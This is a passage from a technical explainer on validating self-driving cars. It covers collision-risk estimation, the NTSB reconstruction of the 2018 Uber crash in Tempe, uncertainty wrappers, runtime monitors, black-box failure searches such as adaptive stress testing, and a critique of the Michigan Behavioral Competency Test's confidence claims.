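| Chance that she is in the strip | 2.3% | 77% |
| Contribution to the risk | 1.8% | 15.4% |

The contributions add up to 17%. Multiplying this by the 70% chance that she is real gives a collision probability of 12% if neither she nor the car reacts.

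A planner that receives only the most likely future, in which she stands a metre clear of the strip, would find no collision and drive on. Averaging the two futures doesn't help, because her average position is still 0.56 metres outside the strip. If the software also discards detections with scores below 0.75, the planner receives no information about her.

To estimate the risk of a collision along a whole path, the software can sample perhaps 1,000 possible futures, move the car along its path in each, and count those in which the car and the pedestrian overlap at any time. Adding up separate probabilities for each moment would count some collisions repeatedly, since a person who is in the way after 1.9 seconds is probably still there after 2.0. A sample of 1,000 is too small to measure a risk of one in 10,000, so rare futures need more samples or a separate calculation.

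The planner also has to account for how the car can react later. With the braking parameters in the EU regulation, the car needs about 11 metres to stop from 36 km/h but only 3.3 metres from 18 km/h. If a pedestrian steps out when the car is 8 metres away, only the slower car can stop in time. Slowing down also makes any collision that still happens less severe.

In *What to verify if your driving functions depend on machine learning?*, Fränzle proposes combining statistical guarantees for individual outputs with the structure of the software and the constraints of the physical world. One physical constraint is that an object's past movement stays the same when the software changes its label. The software in an Uber test vehicle did not apply this constraint in 2018, which led to a fatal crash. Fränzle regards traditional safety mechanisms as a way to connect the performance of perception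 to the safety of the whole driving function.

### How changing labels reset the forecast in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, the Uber vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system (ADS) under development was driving, and the operator supposed to supervise it was looking down while her phone streamed a television show. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had recorded.

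| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
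| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors tracked her for more than five seconds, but whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and forecast her path from the new label alone. It treated "other" objects as stationary and assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A forecast based on all her positions, whatever the label, would probably have shown something moving across the road towards the car's lane.

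The late forecast left too little time to brake. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full force. To stop short of the pedestrian from 44 mph under those limits, the car had to start braking about 41 metres away, 2.1 seconds before it would have reached her at that speed. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second, and the car hit her at 39 mph. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

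Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation included several changes, so it doesn't show how much keeping the history contributed. Volvo, which built the car, simulated its own emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, but the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

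### Uncertainty wrappers

The collision calculation depends on the detector's score of 0.7 being right for the present conditions. An uncertainty wrapper is software placed around a model that separately estimates the model's error rate, without using its weights or scores. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018) gives a reason for this separation: the best inputs for estimating uncertainty need not be the best inputs for the task. For example, a rain sensor can't recognise a stop sign but can help predict when a camera will miss one.

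Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe the parts of a wrapper. Developers build and use one as follows:

1. They define the error that counts, such as missing a stop sign.
2. They list conditions that might cause it, such as rain, darkness, blur or a dirty lens, and find a way to measure each one in the car.
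3. A decision tree splits the data into groups with similar error rates. One group might be "dark, with heavy rain" and another "daylight, with a clean lens".
4. The developers count the errors in each group again, using fresh data that represents the intended conditions. They then calculate an upper bound on the true error rate at a chosen confidence level.
5. In the car, the wrapper measures the conditions, finds the matching group and reports its bound.
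6. A separate check estimates the probability that the input is out of scope, for example because the car has crossed a border into a country with different signs.

The upper bound matters most for small groups. If a group contains 200 independent examples and no errors, the upper bound on its error rate at 99.9% confidence is 3.4%. With 1,000 examples and no errors, it is 0.7%.

Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the model always fails there. If p is the bound within scope and q is the probability of being out of scope, the combined bound is

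p(1 − q) + q

In their example, the component may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs, at 99.99% confidence. If the car never leaves the scope, the component passes with fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 test images. A count of 200 would match the target exactly and leave no allowance for chance. If q is 0.05%, the bound on the miss rate within scope has to fall to 0.15%. Estimating q requires expert judgement as well as fleet data, and q rises over time as signs and streets change.

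In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested an uncertainty wrapper on images of German traffic signs. They added nine kinds of simulated image defects, using historical weather data to make the combinations realistic. The recogniser misclassified 7.9% of single images. Taking a majority vote over all the images of a sign seen up to that point reduced the error rate to 5.6% on average and to 3.7% by the tenth image.

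Combining the uncertainties of successive images is harder because their errors can share a cause. If each of three images has a 10% chance of error, multiplying gives a 0.1% chance that all three are wrong, but dirt on the lens may spoil all three. Groß and colleagues found that multiplication made the estimates highly overconfident, while always using the most uncertain image made them too cautious. Their wrapper instead learned to estimate uncertainty from features of the whole series, such as the share of images that agreed with the majority vote. In 65.9% of cases, it could bound the chance of error at 0.72% with 99.9% confidence.

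That confidence may be too high, because the images came in series of ten, so a group with the minimum of 200 images could cover as few as 20 approaches to a sign. The study also left out the scope check. An error rate of 0.72% is still high for a safety function. Bounding the error rate at one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 69,000 independent examples in the group with no errors.

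The boundaries between a wrapper's groups are also abrupt. A pedestrian 14.9 metres away may receive a much lower uncertainty than one at 15.1 metres, although the detector sees almost the same image. Gerber and colleagues tried five ways to smooth these jumps in simulated pedestrian detection. All five worked, and averaging many decision trees gave the most promising accuracy, but the results were harder to interpret and took more computing. Even with smoothing, a wrapper uses only the conditions on its list. If clothing isn't listed, a pedestrian in an unusual raincoat gets the same bound as everyone else in that weather. Unlike a detection score, though, a wrapper can report a high miss rate for fog even when the detector outputs no box.

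### What CUBICS adds

A wrapper's bounds stay fixed until developers recalibrate it. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method that keeps updating the estimates with data from the road. The model can run in "shadow mode", in which the software records its outputs but doesn't use them to drive. CUBICS divides the operational design domain (ODD) into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and counts successes and failures in each. If r is the number of successes and s the number of failures, then

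belief = r / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

expected success rate = belief + a × uncertainty

where a is the success rate assumed before seeing any data. The uncertainty here is the assessor's, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the car can't tell which situation it is in, CUBICS divides each observation between the possible ones. For example, a failure might count as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 in dry weather.

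Herd and colleagues applied this to a detector called YOLOv12 and the BDD100K driving dataset, with a set to 0.5.

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

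The overall figure of 65.3% barely reflects the poor result in fog because only 22 of the 24,650 people appeared in fog. Herd and colleagues treat this result mainly as a reason to collect more data. But if the 22 detection results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is roughly 8% to 45%, which is enough to conclude that the detector is clearly worse in fog than in clear daylight. The main doubt is whether the results are independent, since several of the people may appear in the same image.

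CUBICS also combines the situations into one estimate, weighted by how often each occurs. For people, this gives the same 65.3% as the simple total but about 21 times the uncertainty, because it accounts for the limited evidence in rare situations. The assumed rate a matters only where data are scarce. Changing it from 0.1 to 0.9 moved the estimate for fog from 22% to 28% and left the estimate for clear daytime almost unchanged. Wrong weather labels are a bigger problem, because even a few successes from clear days, mislabelled as a rare situation, can make that situation look much safer.

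The method counts all misses equally, as an ordinary test score does. It never discounts old evidence, although a detector's performance can change. The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with three values each produce 59,049 combinations, most of which would have little or no data. Herd and colleagues suggest grouping the combinations in a hierarchy. They tested CUBICS on only one component and leave chains of components for future work.

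### Runtime monitors and what a driverless car can do

Estimates of uncertainty make the car safer only if they change how it drives. A runtime monitor can compare them with a limit, or it can check the model's output against a simpler system. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, take the second approach. Their safety layer detects obstacles from the geometry of the lidar points, without machine learning. They can prove that it detects any obstacle whose height y at distance x satisfies

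y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The formula also gives a maximum speed at which the car can still stop for such an obstacle. If the learned detector misses it, the safety layer overrides the planned action.

An earlier version of this design always stopped the car, even for obstacles beside its lane. The new version uses the learned model's lane detection to choose a response. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores those farther away. With a suitable planner, the safety layer can also request a new plan that avoids the obstacle, and then brake only if that plan is unsafe.

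The proof assumes that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian stepping into the road. It also assumes that the sensors and the lane detection work correctly. Bansal and colleagues argue that lane detection is safe for the monitor to use because it doesn't depend on the learned obstacle detector. However, the two share cameras and lidar, so fog or a dirty sensor could impair both at once.

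In Tempe, the software's last resort was a human operator. A car without a driver has other options:

| Response | Where it helps | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The car may need more time to see or react | Following traffic may not expect it |
| Widen margins | An object's position is uncertain | There may be no room |
| Ask remote staff | The car is stopped or can wait for advice | The answer may take many seconds |
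| Stop safely | The system can no longer drive reliably | Some places are dangerous to stop in |

The right response depends on the source of the uncertainty. In the example with the vans, moving the car's path half a metre farther from the woman almost eliminates the risk of hitting her if she waits. But it reduces the total collision probability only from 12% to 10%, because most of the risk comes from the possibility that she steps out. Slowing down reduces that risk much more. Remote staff can't help in time, because a car at 36 km/h travels 100 metres in the ten seconds an employee might need to understand the scene.

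### Predicting failures from uncertainty

A monitor that reacts to uncertainty is useful only if uncertainty rises before the car fails. Grewal and colleagues tested this on 265 failures in a simulator, where they compared ensembles and dropout. Some failures occurred in rain, snow, fog or darkness, which were missing from the training data, and others in sunshine with networks that the researchers had deliberately made faulty. They looked for alarms in each of the last three seconds before a failure.

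Detection rates were lower at longer warning times, which the averages don't show. A five-member ensemble detected every failure in the last second before it happened, 97% between one and two seconds before, and 84% between two and three seconds before. Earlier research with the same simulator suggested that three seconds are enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph, so the 84% figure is the most relevant for a monitor meant to prevent failures.

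There were no false alarms in the tests with faulty networks, but in extreme weather only 42% of the ensemble's alarms were correct. SelfOracle, an older monitor that checks how well a second network can reconstruct the camera image, detected 95% of failures in extreme weather, and 72% of its alarms were correct. A 50-member ensemble made no errors in these conditions, but it needs ten times as many networks. The experiment tested only lane keeping, so it doesn't show that uncertainty would rise before a car fails to brake for a pedestrian.

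### Why rare failures produce mostly false alarms

Grewal and colleagues set the threshold for the five-member ensemble to give an expected false-alarm rate of 0.1% in normal driving. A monitor with that rate per frame, checking ten frames a second, would produce one false alarm every 100 seconds on average, or 36 an hour. If the car had one dangerous failure in 1,000 hours and the monitor always detected it, there would be 36,000 false alarms for each correct one. The share of alarms that are correct in a test with many failures is therefore a poor guide to the share on the road.

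Developers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, though this delays the response to a real hazard. Groß and colleagues found that errors in successive frames tend to occur together. If false alarms come in runs of 20 frames, there is one run about every 33 minutes, and requiring three alarms in a row removes hardly any of these runs. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in three years of continuous driving.

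The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on what the car does after an alarm. Passengers might accept the car easing off the throttle every half hour, but emergency braking that often would be dangerous. Uber tried to prevent false alarms from triggering emergency braking by delaying the braking for one second, which was most of the time left before the crash in Tempe. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and limited its test vehicles to 25 mph. It told the NTSB that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms at that speed.

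## Black-box tests that search for failures

Uncertainty estimates and runtime monitors apply to parts of the driving software. How those parts work together also affects whether the car stops for the woman between the vans. The most direct way to test this is to stage the encounter and record what the car does, which an outside assessor can do with a finished vehicle.

### The parts of a black-box test

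| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| System under test | Version 8.2 of the driving software, with or without the real car |
| Inputs the tester controls | When the woman steps out, how fast she walks, the light, the other traffic |
| Simulator or track | Whatever moves the car and the woman and supplies the sensor signals |
| Pass rule | The car must not touch her |
| Stopping rule | The test ends after 500 runs or at the first collision |

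*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks for such tests. The first, falsification, is to find any input that makes the system fail. The second is to find the most likely failure, which requires a model of how often each input occurs. The third is to estimate the probability of failure, which requires a different kind of sampling from the searches described here.

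It helps if the pass rule produces a number as well as a verdict. Suppose the car must always stay at least 1 metre from the woman. Corso and colleagues describe a measure called robustness, which for this rule is

robustness = smallest distance during the run − 1 m

A run in which the car comes within 1.4 metres scores 0.4, and one in which it comes within 0.7 metres scores −0.3 and fails. A search can use the score to rank passing runs by how close they came to failure.

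The rule must also cover collisions that no car could avoid. At 50 km/h the car needs 1.41 seconds to avoid a pedestrian, so it will hit one who steps out one second ahead of it, however good the software is. Leaving out such runs keeps the test fair, but it can also leave out collisions that happened because the car drove past the vans too fast.

*Ensuring Safety in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Frischknecht-Gruber, Ricchiuto and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual test environments. In software-in-the-loop testing, the driving software runs while a simulator supplies everything else. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds real components, such as the car's computer, and feeds them generated signals. Closed-track testing uses the real vehicle and puts nobody in danger, but cost limits how complex the traffic can be. Testers therefore tend to search for failures in simulation, where runs are cheap,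 and repeat selected cases on the track.

Testing often stops at an arbitrary point, such as when the budget runs out. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) instead calculates a stopping rule. To check a developer's claim that a model fails in 5% of cases, give or take half a percentage point, it requires at least 9,326 tests with no more than 513 failures. This rule is less strict than it looks, because 513 failures are 5.5% of the tests, so a model that really fails 5.5% of the time would pass about half the time. The true failure rate would have to reach about 5.9% before the test rejected the model 95% of the time.

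### Testing a model on images and a car in traffic

The easiest black-box test to run feeds stored images to a perception model and compares its outputs with the labels. This is an open-loop, or offline, test, because the model's output has no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop, or online, test, the output affects later images, as it does in traffic, where a small steering error slightly changes the camera's view of the road a moment later.

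Small errors can add up in a closed loop. A car travelling at 10 metres a second with a heading error of one degree drifts 17 centimetres sideways each second, or 87 centimetres in five seconds. If the error alternates between left and right, the car stays in its lane, even though the average size of the error on stored images may be the same.

*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) tested networks that steer a simulated car, and found that whenever tests on stored images disagreed with closed-loop tests, the stored images gave the more favourable result. A follow-up, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), found that testing on images missed many of the safety violations that appeared in closed loop, while large errors on images always led to severe violations there. A bad result on images is therefore a good reason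 to stop and retrain a steering network, but a good result is only weak evidence that it will drive safely. Errors on images predict safety violations less reliably for an object detector, because later software can correct some of them and others don't affect the manoeuvre.

Closed-loop tests have the opposite gap when the simulator gives the planner true positions instead of camera images, which is common because it saves a great deal of computing. The planner is then never tested on a pedestrian the detector missed, so a pass shows only that the car behaves well when it perceives everything correctly.

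### Scenario tests, random sampling and combinations

A scenario test starts from a situation that people already consider important, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The tester describes it with a few parameters, gives each a range, and picks concrete values for each run. Utesch, Brandies and colleagues, in *Towards behaviour based testing to understand the black box of autonomous cars*, compare this kind of assessment to a driving test, in which an examiner judges a learner's behaviour without knowing what goes on in the learner's brain. They note that the comparison is imperfect because human learners generalise from a few situations after years of moving around in traffic, whereas two situations that look the same to a person may be very different inputs to a network.

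Fixed scenarios are the best choice when a regulator wants to repeat a test exactly or compare two vehicles. However, they miss situations that nobody included, and developers who know the scenarios can tune the software to them.

Random sampling is the simplest way to choose the values. It requires no theory about where the failures are, and if the values occur as often in the test as on the road, the results can also be used to estimate how often failures happen. But it works badly for rare failures. If one encounter in 1,000 ends in a collision, 500 random runs have only a 39% chance of finding one, and raising that to 95% takes about 3,000 runs.

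Combinatorial sampling spreads the tests more evenly. Five conditions with four values each, such as four kinds of weather and four kinds of clothing, have 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen tests can include every pair of values from different conditions. These few tests can find a failure that occurs whenever it is raining and the pedestrian wears a raincoat. They can easily miss a failure that also requires darkness, because they include only a quarter of the combinations of any three conditions.

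Combinatorial tests give rare combinations as much weight as common ones, so the share of tests a model passes does not measure its accuracy on the road. Wiesbrock and Großmann demonstrated this with a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians, for which the developer's accuracy figure was about 95.5%. Test sets in which all attribute values appeared equally often gave clearly different figures. The results were closer to the developer's figure when the tests matched how often each attribute occurs, and closer still when they also matched which attributes occur together.

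### Optimisation against a danger score

Random and combinatorial tests don't learn from earlier runs. A search does, by using a danger score to decide what to try next. A common score is time to collision, the gap to another road user divided by the closing speed. If the gap is 12 metres and the car is closing at 6 metres a second, the time to collision is 2 seconds. The tester records the smallest value in each run and looks for inputs that make it smaller. An evolutionary search for dangerous versions of the encounter between the vans might work like this:

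1. The tester simulates 50 random cases, varying when the woman steps out and how fast she walks.
2. The software ranks them by their smallest time to collision and keeps the ten most dangerous.
3. It makes 40 new cases by mixing the values of those ten and changing them slightly.
4. It simulates the new cases and repeats the process until the car hits her or the budget runs out.

This search works well if danger rises gradually on the way to a failure. It can get stuck on a case that is more dangerous than all its neighbours but still not a failure. It also gets no guidance towards failures that occur without a gradual rise in danger. For example, if the detector misses everyone in a certain raincoat, making the woman walk faster doesn't help the search find that failure.

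A poor score can also mislead the search. In the University of Michigan tests described below, an oncoming car sometimes passed the test vehicle side by side without touching it. The smallest time to collision in these runs was between 0.002 and 0.09 seconds, because the calculation used only the distance along the road. A search guided by this measure would have kept returning to harmless passes.

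### Bayesian optimisation

When each run takes minutes or hours, even a few thousand are too many. Bayesian optimisation reduces the number by fitting a cheap statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results so far. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) sets out the procedure for a scenario with continuous parameters:

1. The tester simulates a few starting cases and records how dangerous each one was.
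2. The software fits the surrogate, usually a Gaussian process, which predicts the danger of every untested case and the uncertainty of that prediction.
3. An acquisition function combines the two into one number, and the software picks the case where it is highest.
4. The tester simulates that case, adds the result to the data and refits the surrogate.

One widely used acquisition function adds twice the prediction's standard deviation to the predicted danger. Suppose the surrogate predicts a danger of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05 for one case, and 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.20 for another. The first case scores 0.70 and the second 0.80, so the software tries the second, whose predicted danger is lower but much less certain.

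Testers can also use the surrogate to find which parameters matter. *AutoODD* (2025) reports that researchers have combined Gaussian processes with sensitivity analysis to rank scenario parameters by their effect on safety, and have restricted the search to fewer dimensions to make it more efficient. The method's main weakness is that it works poorly with many parameters. A few dozen runs may be enough for two or three parameters, but with 30 they leave too much space between the tested cases. The usual surrogates also rely on the assumption that similar cases have similar results, so they can smooth over a narrow region in which the car suddenly fails.

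### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures depend on a sequence of events, such as a pedestrian hesitating, stepping back and then running. A test that sets only her starting position and speed will never produce that sequence. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls the car's surroundings and chooses a disturbance at every moment. It uses reinforcement learning, trying actions and gradually choosing more often those that earn a higher reward. The reward is highest when likely disturbances alone lead to a collision.

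Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a commercial self-driving truck's planner in a simulated scenario where a car cuts in ahead. The program could change only the position at which the truck perceived the car. At each step, its reward was the logarithm of the probability of that shift, so implausibly large shifts received low rewards. If the run ended without a collision, the program received a penalty that grew with the smallest distance between the vehicles.

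| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random position errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing, after training | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling, after training | 300 | 3.1% |

The 94.6% measures how well the program learned to cause crashes, and doesn't mean that the truck crashes in most cut-ins. The random runs are the only ones in which errors occurred as often as the noise model assumed. They show, with 95% confidence, that the collision rate is below about 0.15% for that cut-in and noise model.

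Nearly all the failures from adaptive stress testing followed a similar pattern. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) says that falsification methods in general are likely to settle on one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave others unexplored. One remedy is diffusion-based sampling, which trains a generative model on the error sequences that brought the vehicles closest together, draws new sequences from the model, and repeats. In the truck experiment, it found more varied collisions involving much more probable errors, but each collision cost about 52 cents of computing time, compared with 2 cents for adaptive stress testing.

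Testers still have to examine each collision to determine its cause. Of the nine that diffusion-based sampling found, the truck could not physically have braked hard enough to avoid four, and Warner and colleagues attributed the other five to the planner. The noise model includes errors in the car's perceived position but not missed detections, so the search can't find collisions caused by failing to detect the car. The model also treats errors at successive moments as independent, so a fault that shifts the car's perceived position in the same direction for two seconds may be far more likely than the model implies.

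*Dynasto* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to control how other road users behave during the run and an evolutionary search to choose the starting conditions. Its stated aim is to find failures that are varied and plausible, because developers have little use for many versions of the same crash or for crashes that depend on implausible behavior, such as a pedestrian running at 40 km/h.

### Altered and generated sensor data

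Most of these searches change what happens on the road. A tester can instead change the sensor data, for example by adding fog to a recorded image or giving the woman a different coat. These edits don't move her, so if the detector finds her in the original image but not in the edited one, the tester can recognise the failure without labelling either image. Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues list such alterations among adversarial testing methods, along with sudden obstacles and simulated cyberattacks.

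Edited recordings suit tests of perception but not of driving. If the tested car brakes earlier than the car that made the recording, the next frame shows the street from the wrong position. A simulator that generates camera and lidar data as the car moves avoids this problem. CARLA, an open-source simulator built on a game engine, does this for a range of vehicles and weather conditions. Newer learned models can generate whole video scenes.

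Generated data introduce their own errors. A detector may miss a pedestrian because the simulator rendered her badly, and developers then waste time on a failure that isn't real. It may also detect a pedestrian only because the simulator rendered her too clearly, which hides a real failure. It makes sense to repeat the important cases with a physical dummy before redesigning anything or relying on a pass.

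### Why an unsuccessful search gives no failure rate

If a search runs 5,000 cases without a collision, we can't calculate an upper bound on the collision rate from the number of runs, even if we adjust that number. If the cases had been independent random encounters, the rate would be below about 0.06% at 95% confidence. But the search chose each case based on earlier results, and in proportions unrelated to how often the cases occur. It may have spent 4,900 runs in one harmless region of the parameter space.

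A search can also miss failures because it is badly set up. Before their main experiment, Warner and colleagues tried different settings for the learning program, with 300 runs each against the same truck software. One setting was the learning rate, which determines how strongly new results change the program's behaviour. At a rate of 0.0003, 96% of runs ended in a collision, compared with only 3% at 0.001. A tester who had tried only the second rate might have thought the truck software much more robust.

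A search that finds no failures is more convincing if the same search can find known faults. The tester can plant faults in a copy of the software, such as a half-second delay before braking, and count how many the search finds. If it finds none of them, its failure to find problems in the original software should not reassure anyone. Even finding all the planted faults does not show how often the original software fails.

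### The Behavioral Competency Test

In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a scenario test meant for outside assessors in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. They compare it to a driving test and pair it with a separate method for estimating crash rates. They cite a study in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Most driving is also uneventful, so this figure doesn't show that ordinary situations are especially risky, but it is a good reason to test them.

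The results are in Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. The test covers 14 skills, called behavioural competencies, with 783 cases in total. For the first skill, responding to a car that cuts in, the researchers built the cases as follows:

1. They described a cut-in by two numbers, the gap and the difference in speed at the moment the other car starts to move sideways. The other car then holds its speed and doesn't react. The tester can't set the test vehicle's own speed, because it is a black box.
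2. They extracted 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public collection of recorded traffic, to learn which combinations occur.
3. For each combination, they calculated the gentlest braking that would avoid a collision, and compared it with how hard human drivers brake.
4. They chose 36 cases from the low, medium and high risk levels, with the densest sampling at the high level.
5. They ran each case three times, because the software doesn't always behave the same way. One collision in any run fails the whole competency.

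| Risk level | Braking needed (m/s²) | Compared with human braking | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Below 0.27 | Gentlest 20% | No |
| Low | 0.27 to 1.96 | Next 70% | Yes |
| Medium | 1.96 to 4.41 | Next 9% | Yes |
| High | 4.41 to 7.06 | Hardest 1% | Yes |
| Infeasible | Above 7.06 | Beyond the assumed limit on a dry road | No |

The tests ran Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in a simulation of the university's test track. It failed 8 of the 14 competencies and passed 6: cut-ins, following another vehicle, a vehicle drifting over from the next lane in the same direction, pedestrians at a crosswalk, a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane, and traffic lights.

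| Failed competency | Cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% |
| Oncoming vehicle drifting into the lane | 51 | 71.2% |
| Vehicle turning left across the car's path | 99 | 55.6% |
| Vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 45.9% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32.4% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% |
| Vehicle turning right into the car's path | 72 | 2.8% |
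| Unprotected left turn | 91 | 2.6% |

These percentages are not crash rates for ordinary driving, since the cases overrepresent dangerous moments. They also don't measure Autoware's perception, because the simulator gave it the true positions of all other road users, including the pedestrians the car hit. When the car braked for these pedestrians, it started 1.0 to 3.1 seconds after they began to cross and usually braked too gently. At crosswalks, it braked within 1.5 seconds and hit nobody in 150 runs. When oncoming vehicles drifted into its lane, it did not steer aside in any of 153 runs.

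A run passes as long as the vehicles don't touch, even if the driving is poor. Autoware passed the test with the stopped vehicle, but in a third of the runs it drove past without stopping, once with only 24 centimetres of clearance. Each run is therefore also graded from aggressive to ultra-conservative. In the test with a vehicle drifting over in the same direction, about half of the runs were graded aggressive.

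Running a test case three times reveals some unpredictable behaviour but not all of it. If a case ends in a collision one time in three, there is a 30% chance that three runs will show none. If it ends in a collision one time in ten, the chance is 73%.

The researchers also tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, on a physical track. They used a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms that a vehicle can drive over. A satellite positioning unit on the Tesla told the platforms when to move, while the Tesla relied only on its own sensors. It passed all ten cases, five with a car turning left across its path and five with the child crossing outside a crosswalk. Liu and colleagues present this as a demonstration that the test works on a commercial car. Even if the ten cases had been random and independent, passing them all would show only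 that the failure rate was below about 26%, at 95% confidence. The result also can't be compared fairly with Autoware's, because Autoware faced 132 cases in the same two competencies.

### Do 36 passes justify 95% confidence?

Liu and colleagues chose the number of cases to give a confidence level of 95%. If the 36 cut-in cases had been independent random draws, each run once, 36 passes would show at that confidence only that the car fails in fewer than about 8% of such cut-ins. Running the same cases three times doesn't produce 108 independent cases. The researchers reached a stronger conclusion by assuming that a car that passes one case will very probably pass the cases near it.

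In their method, each passed case vouches for a neighbourhood around it. The radius is 1/δ, where δ is the risk assigned to the case, so an easy case vouches for more of the parameter space than a hard one. The confidence is then

confidence = 1 − average probability of failure in the neighbourhoods

Here, 95% confidence is an expected success rate, which differs from its usual meaning and would still allow the car to fail in one covered situation in 20. The result also depends on the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case. For cut-ins, Liu and colleagues set the probability of no hidden failure to 1. Taken literally, this assumption alone makes the confidence 100% throughout the neighbourhoods after any number of passes. The method paper gives no values for δ either, so readers can't recalculate the required number of cases.

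The study's data give several reasons to doubt the assumption. Some cases gave different results when repeated. In one with a vehicle turning right into its path, Autoware braked and avoided a collision in two runs but didn't brake at all in the third. The time to collision at the start was 1.26 to 1.28 seconds in the runs without a collision and 1.25 seconds in the run with one.

Similar cases also had different results. Four of the cases with oncoming vehicles started with a time to collision between 2.18 and 2.28 seconds. Autoware avoided a crash in all three runs of one case and crashed in all nine runs of the other three. The vehicles' speeds may have differed, so the cases may be less alike than their times to collision suggest, but a tester who had sampled only the case without crashes would have seen no problem.

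The risk levels are an even weaker guide. They reflect what is hard for a human driver. Autoware hit the pedestrian away from a crosswalk in 21 of 27 low-risk runs (78%) and 33 of 45 high-risk runs (73%). In some of the high-risk cases, it had already passed before the pedestrian reached its path. In two low-risk roundabout cases, it pulled ahead of a merging vehicle and braked for no good reason, and the other vehicle hit it from behind in all six runs. These results contradict the assumption in low-risk cases, where the method relies on it most because the neighbourhoods are largest.

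All of these examples come from competencies that Autoware failed, for which nobody claimed 95% confidence. The cut-in test has a different weakness, which is that it rarely required hard braking. Autoware braked at an average of about 2 m/s² in nearly every run, whatever the situation required, and only two of the 108 runs required more. Only one required the 4.41 m/s² or more that the high-risk label implies. The 36 passes are therefore good evidence that Autoware handles cut-ins that require gentle braking, but almost no evidence about those that require hard braking.

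Wiesbrock and Großmann make a similar assumption, which they call the uniformity hypothesis. They divide the possible inputs into groups and assume that every case in a group has the same probability of failure. This assumption is weaker because it allows for failures within a group. Testers can check it by running more cases from each group and splitting any group whose results vary.

An assessor could check the neighbourhoods by drawing new cases at random from the space between cases the car has passed. A collision would show that the neighbourhoods are too large or that the car is less reliable than assumed. If the car passed 59 independent new cases without a failure, the assessor could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate in that space is below 5%, without assuming anything about neighbours.

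## Black-box tests that estimate how often crashes happen

A list of hard cases can show that a car hits half-hidden pedestrians at dusk, but not how often it will do so in service. The crash rate also depends on how often the car meets such pedestrians, so estimating it requires a model of ordinary traffic.

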